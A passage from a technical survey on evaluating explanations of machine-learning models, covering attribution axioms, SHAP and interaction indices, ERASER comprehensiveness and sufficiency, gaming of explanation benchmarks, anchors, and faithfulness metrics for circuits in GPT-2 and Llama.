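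Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near $x$ and any number $\phi$, some model in the class behaves that way near $x$ while the feature's score is exactly $\phi$. In the simplest case, the output depends on only one feature, and completeness makes that feature's score equal to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline distribution. One can then leave $f$ unchanged near $x$ and change it elsewhere until that average has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

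For example, suppose a lender uses one of two models. Both give 10 points for an income of 30,000 and 4 points for the baseline income of zero, so income gets a score of 6 in both. But near 30,000, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls, and nobody can tell from the score which model the lender uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a user who must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model has. Let $p$ be the user's worst-case probability of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and $q$ the same probability for the second. Then $p + q \le 1$. Flipping a coin gives $p + q = 1$, so no way of interpreting the scores guarantees better accuracy than guessing.

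This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid such cases. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of a score can mislead on average even in a family of functions as simple as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. They have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

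They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions had indicated which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

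The tabular results are stronger evidence against complete methods than the image results, because simpler methods sometimes succeeded where complete ones failed. On images, gradients failed too, so completeness can't fully explain the failures. The image tests also examined single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

### Narrower questions and simpler models

Bilodeau and colleagues' tests concern small changes to one feature, but a complete attribution divides the whole change in output from the baseline among the features. Attributions that add up to that change are useful to someone who wants to divide it. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

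Attributions can also suggest what to investigate. In a related network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. This led them to check the architecture, where they found that the network failed to fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly to answer questions about small changes to its inputs. In their example, the user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's slope is at most 1, roughly 20,000 queries would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

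SHAP values are also more informative when the model is restricted. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so anyone who knows the feature's value and average can recover its weight. In an additive model, where each feature contributes separately, a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, so plotting it for many people shows exactly how the prediction changes with the feature.

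Most models are not additive, and for these models such plots can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model of heart disease. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, but one patient's predicted risk falls if only their age increases. This can happen because changing age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

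They propose adding a card that gives a region around the patient, how much the SHAP values vary there, and upper and lower limits on how the prediction changes with age. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative when they vary little enough over a region with positive probability, although SHAP alone is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. But the limits on the prediction come from changing age and running the model again, so they would be just as useful without the SHAP values.

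### Dropping the sum or adding interactions

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must give the gradient times $(x - x')$, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder has a bound that shrinks as the model becomes closer to linear. Such methods must therefore nearly agree on nearly linear models, and can differ mainly where the model is nonlinear.

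Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. In one version of their method, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly. At $(1,1)$, each check scores one half under AND and 1 under OR. The scores for OR add up to 2, so they no longer divide up the output, but the method distinguishes AND from OR, which symmetric, complete scores cannot do.

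Some methods give up completeness, but by an amount that can be calculated. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages integrated gradients over baselines along the line from $x'$ to $x$. The sum of the scores then falls short of the original total, $f(x) - f(x')$, by the average output at those baselines minus $f(x')$. A user can report this shortfall separately.

Another approach keeps the sum and adds scores for combinations of features. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give each feature the change it makes on its own, and give each pair a score for what its members do together. With two inputs, the pair's score is

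$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

All four loan models now get different scores, so the explanation provides the full 2 bits.

| Model | Shapley values (income, repayment) | Average outputs (income, repayment) | Shapley–Taylor scores (income, repayment, pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Income only | 1, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
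| Repayment only | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Pair scores can also capture relationships between words. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a question-answering model matched "percentage" in the question with "percent" in the passage. Single-word scores miss this kind of match in Sun's fact-checking example.

Scoring combinations of features as well as single features makes the explanation longer and takes much more computation. With 20 features there are 210 single features and pairs, and over a million combinations of all sizes. *SPEX* (2025) avoids listing every combination by searching for a small number of important ones, which works if the model's behaviour depends mainly on those.

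Completeness doesn't determine a unique way to score interactions either. For the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair $c/3$, so the pairs add up to $c$. An older index that doesn't satisfy completeness gives each pair $c/2$, which overstates the total interaction by half.

With three features, the original ambiguity returns if the explanation scores only single features and pairs. Suppose the lender adds an employment check. One model approves applicants who pass all three checks, and another approves those who pass any two. For an applicant who passes all three, each check scores 0 and each pair scores 1/3 under both models. Adding a score for the triple distinguishes the models, but the explanation then has seven scores, which together with the baseline output determine all eight rows of the model's truth table.

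## Keeping or deleting the highlighted input

A program can turn attributions into a highlight by keeping the highest-scoring features and dropping the scores. The highlight is meant to show which part of the input accounts for the output. Anyone who can run the model can test whether it does by deleting the highlighted part, or by deleting everything else.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human highlights, turned the two tests into scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, $r$ the highlighted part of the input, and $x \setminus r$ the rest. Then

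$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 30% without the highlighted words and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on the highlighted words, and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce it. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the figures below follow the original convention.

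Highlighting the whole review scores very well on both measures, even though it doesn't show which words mattered. Deleting the highlighted text leaves the model with no input, and keeping it changes nothing, so sufficiency is exactly 0. ERASER fixes the size of the highlight so that a method can't score better by highlighting more. The method has to rank the words, and the benchmark averages its scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores because any single cut-off would be arbitrary.

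On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, were more plausible than LIME because they matched the human highlights better, but they were less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, which was only 0.129.

### Redundancy and joint necessity

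The example of the loan applicant who passes both checks shows what we can learn from the two scores. Deleting a check here means treating the applicant as having failed it.

| Model | Income highlighted: comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Both highlighted: comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| OR | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Income only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Repayment only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

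Suppose an applicant passes both the income and repayment checks. If the model approves anyone who passes either check (OR), keeping income alone preserves the approval, but deleting income changes nothing because repayment is also enough. If the model requires both checks (AND), deleting income reverses the decision, and so does keeping income alone.

With only income highlighted, comprehensiveness equals $1 - f(0,1)$ and sufficiency equals $1 - f(1,0)$. The auditor can therefore work out both unknown outputs from the two scores, gaining 2 bits. Highlighting both checks gives perfect scores for every model, so the auditor gains 0 bits. The auditor can learn more from a highlight with bad scores than from one with perfect scores, provided that someone reports the scores too.

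Some of this information disappears if researchers merge the scores. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average each measure over every highlight size from zero words to all of them, then subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness. If we rank income first, the result for the loan models is

$$\frac{f(1,0) - f(0,1)}{3},$$

which is 0 for both AND and OR. The Shapley values depended on the same difference, and failed to distinguish the two models for the same reason.

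Text is often redundant. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of the three adjectives may leave the prediction unchanged.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) proposes a way to detect both patterns in a large highlight by removing words from it at random and tracking how quickly each measure gets worse. If both loan checks are highlighted and we drop one, the highlight keeps its perfect sufficiency for the OR model but loses its comprehensiveness. The opposite happens for the AND model. If both measures get worse only slowly, the highlight probably contains many irrelevant words. The method can therefore identify padded highlights that the original scores would reward.

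Carton and colleagues applied this method to highlights made by people. The highlights in film reviews contained much redundancy, while those for questions that require several sentences of a document relied on the sentences in combination.

### When an empty highlight looks sufficient

A model may not need any input to reach its prediction. One of Carton and colleagues' datasets consists of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. The annotators had nothing to highlight in harmless comments, and the model that Carton and colleagues tested, a version of the language model RoBERTa, predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." the empty highlight had a sufficiency of 0.029, which is nearly perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0.

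Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's output for an empty input. If $d = m(x) - m(\varnothing)$ is positive, their normalised scores are equivalent to

$$\frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{d} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{d},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, with high values good for both. An empty highlight now scores 0 on both. Before the correction, highlights for harmless comments seemed more sufficient than highlights for attacks. Afterwards they were barely better than nothing.

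Even with the correction, a highlight of the whole text scores 1 on both measures, so highlights still need to be compared at fixed sizes. The scores also become unstable when $d$ is small. For the comment above, a change of 0.01 in the model's probability would move a normalised score by about a third. The low score for harmless comments partly reflects a weakness of highlights themselves. The model may predict that a comment is harmless because no part of it is an attack, and no selection of words can express that.

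### Inputs unlike the training data

A review with 90% of its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. Many researchers have worried that the model's output might then change because the text is strange rather than because an important word is gone. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak because, for a particular trained model, replacing the words did cause the change. They object instead that the result may have little to do with what the model learned.

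They imagine a model that classifies the sentiment of single words, where deleting a word means replacing it with a special mask symbol. Every deletion then produces the same input, a lone mask, and every explanation depends on the model's output for it. Because the model wasn't trained on masks, that output depends largely on things like the network's random initial weights, but people who read the explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

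Hase and colleagues' remedy is to also train the model on texts with some words hidden. For each dataset, they trained ten copies of the language model BERT in the usual way and ten more on batches that also included a copy of every text with 50–95% of its words hidden at random. The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

They then ran a simple search that tried random highlights and kept the best, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the search reached an average sufficiency of −1.54 percentage points for the ordinary models, meaning that the best highlights made them slightly more confident than the full text did. The models trained on damaged texts had a much worse sufficiency of 15.38 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness fell from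 55.78 to 31.62 points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to get, because a search can more easily find a deletion that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The size of the effect varies, with comprehensiveness getting worse on every dataset but sufficiency changing a lot only on SNLI.

The remedy also produces a different model, so it suits developers who want a model they can explain later but doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a finished one. Ablation inside networks raises the same difficulty, because it can create internal signals that no normal input produces.

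A developer can get good scores by exploiting the difference between real and damaged texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this by putting a detector in front of a BERT model. The detector classifies each text as an ordinary input, a highlight on its own, or an input with its highlight missing. Ordinary inputs go to the original model, so its predictions and highlights stay the same. The program reports complete confidence in the predicted class for a highlight on its own, and zero confidence in that class for a text without its highlight.

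On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For random highlights it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME got without the trick. (Hsia and colleagues report identical figures for random highlights on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error, but the other methods show the same pattern.)

The inflated scores are accurate in a narrow sense, since the altered program does lose its confidence when the highlighted text is deleted, but only on texts that no user would submit. On real reviews, the program behaves as it did before, and the highlights are no better.

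### Highlights that encode the answer

Some systems learn to produce highlights as part of making a prediction. A selector network receives the whole input and picks out a few features, and a predictor network receives only those features. DeYoung and colleagues treat such highlights as faithful by construction, provided the two networks are independent, because the predictor has no other input.

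Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show what can go wrong when the two networks train together. They applied a method called L2X to images of handwritten digits and let the selector highlight only one pixel, yet the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel of a 7 looks much like one pixel of a 4, but its position can encode the digit. The selector recognises the digit and highlights a pixel at a position that the predictor has learned to associate with it.

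Such a highlight is almost perfectly sufficient for its own predictor, but it hides which part of the model recognizes the class. Jethani and colleagues prove that producing such highlights is the best strategy under common training objectives, which reward accurate predictions and small highlights. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, an optimal selector never needs to highlight more than one feature.

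Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to detect the code. It is a separate model trained on images with about half the pixels hidden at random. It wasn't trained on the selector's choices, so it couldn't learn what the positions meant. With L2X's single pixels, it identified 11.4% of the digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They also used a predictor of this kind to train a selector, a method they call REAL-X. REAL-X's predictor identified 93.8% of the digits from the selector's highlights, and EVAL-X identified 86.7%.

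A selector can also use a feature without highlighting it. In one of their artificial datasets, the sign of an eleventh number decides whether the label depends on the first two numbers or on the next four. The selector can read the eleventh number and highlight only the relevant group, and the predictor can then infer the sign from which group is highlighted. The eleventh number matters in every case, but L2X highlighted it in only 24.3% of them, while REAL-X always did.

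EVAL-X doesn't settle whether a highlight is faithful either. Hase and colleagues point out that EVAL-X is a different model from the one that made the prediction, so it may rely on different features. Hsia and colleagues found simple ways to encode the label that also get optimal EVAL-X scores.

### Searching for the best score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of a highlight, a program could search for the highlight that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of short comments about films. Their program builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency was 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings.

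Zhou and Shah found little sign that these rankings exploited quirks of the measure. The rankings also did well on average on measures the search hadn't optimised, and they were competitive in tests where the researchers knew which features mattered.

This is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' result, because Zhou and Shah changed only the highlight. Their search could exploit how the model already behaved on damaged texts, but it couldn't change that behaviour. Hase and colleagues' experiments still give reason for caution, since even random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, sometimes with models that had never seen damaged texts in training.

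Zhou and Shah point out that any measure can be turned into an explanation method by searching for the explanation that scores best on it. Any method can also be turned into a measure on which it scores best, such as closeness to its own output. A method may therefore come first on a benchmark only because it shares the benchmark's definition of importance. Its score is better evidence if the method also does well on a test that wasn't used to design it.

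### Rules that keep the prediction

Sufficiency replaces the rest of the input in one particular way. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, make a broader claim about all the inputs that satisfy a rule. In symbols, for a rule $A$ that the input $x$ satisfies, and a random input $z$,

$$\text{precision} = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage} = P(z \text{ satisfies } A).$$

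The features in an anchor may not be the ones with the best sufficiency. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, anchors had worse sufficiency than random search in all ten comparisons. The anchor search checks many variations of an input, so the features it selects won't necessarily do best under a single replacement.

Suppose a lender can explain a denial with either of two rules. The narrow rule has 100% precision and 2% coverage, and the broad rule has 90% precision and 40% coverage. Among 1,000 applicants, they would typically do the following:

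| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants covered | 20 | 400 |
| Correct predictions | 20 | 360 |
| Wrong predictions | 0 | 40 |
| Applicants left unexplained | 980 | 600 |

Accuracy alone favours the narrow rule. To include content, we can calculate how much each rule helps someone predict a random applicant's decision. Let $c$ be the coverage, $p$ the precision, and $b$ the share of all applicants who are denied. The average gain in bits is

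$$c\left[\,p \log_2 \frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-b}\,\right].$$

If the lender denies half of all applicants, the narrow rule gains 0.02 bits and the broad rule about 0.21, roughly ten times as much. But if the lender denies 90% of applicants, the broad rule gains nothing, because picking applicants at random would give the same precision. The narrow rule still gains about 0.003 bits. Comparing precision with the overall denial rate serves the same purpose as Carton and colleagues' comparison with an empty input.

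An applicant covered by both rules might still prefer the narrow one, because it leaves no doubt about the decision. The lender could also write more rules like it. Fifty could cover everyone if they didn't overlap, but then the explanation would be fifty rules long.

The narrow rule's precision is also harder to establish. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the rule covers only about 20. If it holds for all 20, the lender can be 95% confident only that its true precision is above about 86%. The corresponding limit is about 87% for the broad rule, which is correct for 360 of the 400 applicants it covers. The lender therefore can't guarantee a higher precision for the narrow rule than for the broad one. The lender could test the narrow rule on more cases by running the model on invented applicants who satisfy it, but would then have to decide which invented applicants are realistic.

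### Reasons that hold with a chosen probability

Formal methods try to replace sampling with calculation. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, which makes it an anchor with a proven precision of 100%. A probabilistic sufficient reason relaxes the guarantee. The set $S$ qualifies if

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

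where $z_S = x_S$ means that $z$ has the same values as $x$ for the features in $S$, and the user chooses $\delta$. The aim is usually to find a small set, because each feature added to the condition excludes more inputs.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes at least three of five checks, and applicants pass each check independently half the time. For an applicant who passes all five, the lender can name fewer checks, but passing those checks is then a weaker guarantee of approval.

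| Passed checks named | Coverage | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 68.75% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

With $\delta = 0.5$, the smallest reason includes none of the input. An empty explanation can therefore qualify when $\delta$ is low, and how low $\delta$ must be for this to happen depends on how common the output is.

Adding a true fact can also weaken a reason. For example, the AND model rejects an applicant who passes the income check but fails the repayment check. If applicants pass each check independently half the time, the model rejects 75% of all applicants but only 50% of those who pass the income check. Naming the income check therefore lowers the probability of rejection, while naming the failed repayment check raises it to 100%. Because of this, a program that removes features one at a time until the guarantee fails can miss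 a smaller set that works.

For the applicant who passes both checks, passing both is a sufficient reason under all four loan models, so stating it provides 0 bits about which model the lender uses. If the lender also establishes that neither check is sufficient alone, only the AND model remains, so the explanation provides 2 bits.

Calculating the probability exactly is hard for large models. With 30 binary features left open, the calculation must cover over a billion combinations unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. Sampling takes much less computation, but it brings back the uncertainty about precision. The result also depends on the distribution of the open features. In the five-check example, applicants who pass one check probably tend to pass others too, which would change every probability between the first row and the last.

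### Choosing among measures that disagree

The disagreement between measures that Shanklin and colleagues identified would remain even if every technical problem were solved. In their example, a model outputs 20 for an input with four features, and each explanation highlights two of those features.

| Highlight | Output with only the highlight | Output without the highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
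|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness. A third measure, infidelity, tests how well attributions predict changes in the output when the input changes. In this example, the input is changed by deleting one feature at a time, and attributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1 score best because they predict each change in the output exactly. But the two features with the highest attributions have a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14, both worse than the scores of either highlight in the table.

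Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, and its purpose, rather than looking for one correct measure. They apply this approach to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in rejection notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

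This setting favours a reference profile near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One method in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a profile near the threshold, but its worked illustration uses a more favourable one.

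The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries would. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

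Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so both score zero. These two cases are the AND and OR patterns again, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should handle them. They ask evaluators to report which measure they used and why it suits the setting. A lender should also choose the measure before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick the one that makes its notices look best.

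## Circuits: explaining a behaviour with part of the network

Researchers can also keep or delete parts of the network itself. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components, usually MLPs and the attention heads that run in parallel within each attention module, and whose edges carry one component's output to a later component's input. A circuit is the part of this graph that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. To test the claim, they ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

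### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit fills in a missing name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 small that does this. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

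To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution in turn with its value from a sentence with different names, and noted which heads changed the logit difference most. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in 7 classes. They interpret some heads as detecting that "John" appears twice, others as turning attention away from "John", and a class called name movers as copying the remaining name to the output. This interpretation needs its own tests. Two other heads lower the score of the right name.

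The test ablates every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that have the same grammar but mention three different names, with none repeated. This average preserves the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name. With only the circuit intact, the logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

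That number doesn't show whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and introduced a stricter test, which they call completeness. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $M$ the full model. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, the gap

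$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In words, the circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same parts.

Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built up subsets one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The heads in these subsets usually came from several classes, and there was no obvious reason why they belonged together.

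A third test, minimality, checks whether each part is needed. A head passes if removing it noticeably changes the circuit's performance, even if this happens only after some other set of heads has been removed. Removing each head changed performance by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is fairly easy to pass, because Wang and colleagues could choose a different set for each head.

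They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the right name's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, although the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

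The circuit helped predict a new kind of error. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should struggle when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the part where John gives Mary something. On such passages the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

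They also report several gaps. They couldn't explain why the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name attend where they do. They also never ablated the MLPs while testing the circuit, so they were testing 26 heads plus all 12 MLPs. The model can still do the task if any one MLP after the first is removed, but not if all of them are.

### Two heads that back each other up

Logit differences vary from task to task, so later work usually turns the scores into fractions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

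$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain once the circuit is removed. Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency for highlights, and completeness to comprehensiveness.

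The simplest case has two heads, A and B, and a behaviour scored 1 when present and 0 when absent.

| The behaviour requires | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | A | 0 | 0 |
| A only | A | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the above | A and B | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, head A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but deleting it changes nothing because head B does the same job. The one-head circuit is therefore fully faithful but as incomplete as it could be. In the second row, the circuit lacks B but still has a perfect completeness score, and only the faithfulness score reveals the problem.

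A circuit can get both scores right and still lack a part. If a behaviour requires a third head, D, together with either A or B, the circuit made of A and D reproduces it, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating that circuit removes D and destroys the behaviour, so its completeness is 0. Yet the circuit leaves out B, which takes over whenever A fails. The test with subsets detects this, because removing A from both the circuit and the full model stops the behaviour only in the circuit. The two scores correspond to only two of the subsets, the empty set and the whole circuit. The indirect object circuit has a similar structure, with name movers, their backups, and earlier heads that the name movers depend on.

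The table's last row is the whole model, which scores perfectly for any behaviour, just as highlighting the whole input did. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) mentions an earlier suggestion that a good circuit should balance faithfulness and completeness against simplicity, since the whole network is trivially the most faithful and complete.

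### Bringing size into the score

Researchers can account for a circuit's size by plotting its faithfulness and completeness scores against it. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, and kept progressively more of them. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. When they used MLP outputs as the units instead, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. The same behaviour can therefore look compact or diffuse depending on how researchers divide the network.

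Another way is to hold faithfulness fixed and compare circuits by size, as Khadka (2026) did in *MechRL*. Khadka trained a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small's graph, which has roughly 32,000. For a task that involves choosing the right pronoun, the program first found a circuit with 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. After further training, it found one with 390 edges and a faithfulness of 0.995. Khadka also replaced each circuit with a random set of the same number of edges, and these random sets failed on all seven behaviours that the program hadn't seen in training.

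Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, score a method on circuits of many sizes at once. The method has to supply circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% of the network's edges. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

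CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. The whole network gives no method an advantage on either score, because every method has to include it as the largest circuit.

At the benchmark's sizes, a method would get a CMD of about 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained every edge. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so even a random half of the edges recovers almost nothing. The best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on indirect objects in four models. On a harder set of school science questions, the best score was 0.18. Circuits built from whole components did much worse than circuits built from edges, with scores of 0.17 to 0.36 on indirect objects, because including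 a component means including all its outgoing edges.

CPR can exceed 1 because faithfulness can. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark with hidden test data. One entry, which averaged the results of four methods, reached a CPR of 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. This can happen if a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but CMD is the better score for an explanation because it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

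The areas give every circuit size equal weight, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the range. In GPT-2 small, those are the circuits with fewer than about 320 edges, which people have the best chance of understanding. Two methods can therefore have nearly the same CMD but differ greatly at the sizes someone might study, which is a reason to publish the curve too.

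A low CMD also doesn't show that a method finds the right edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for identifying indirect objects, then checked how well each method's ranking separated the circuit's edges from the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Measuring the exact effect of ablating each edge scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD, 0.02, on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mueller and colleagues note that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect when many edges are ablated together.

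### When another task's circuit would do

Random circuits of the same size are a weak baseline, because some components matter for almost everything a model does and any method that finds them will outperform chance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating other tasks' circuits.

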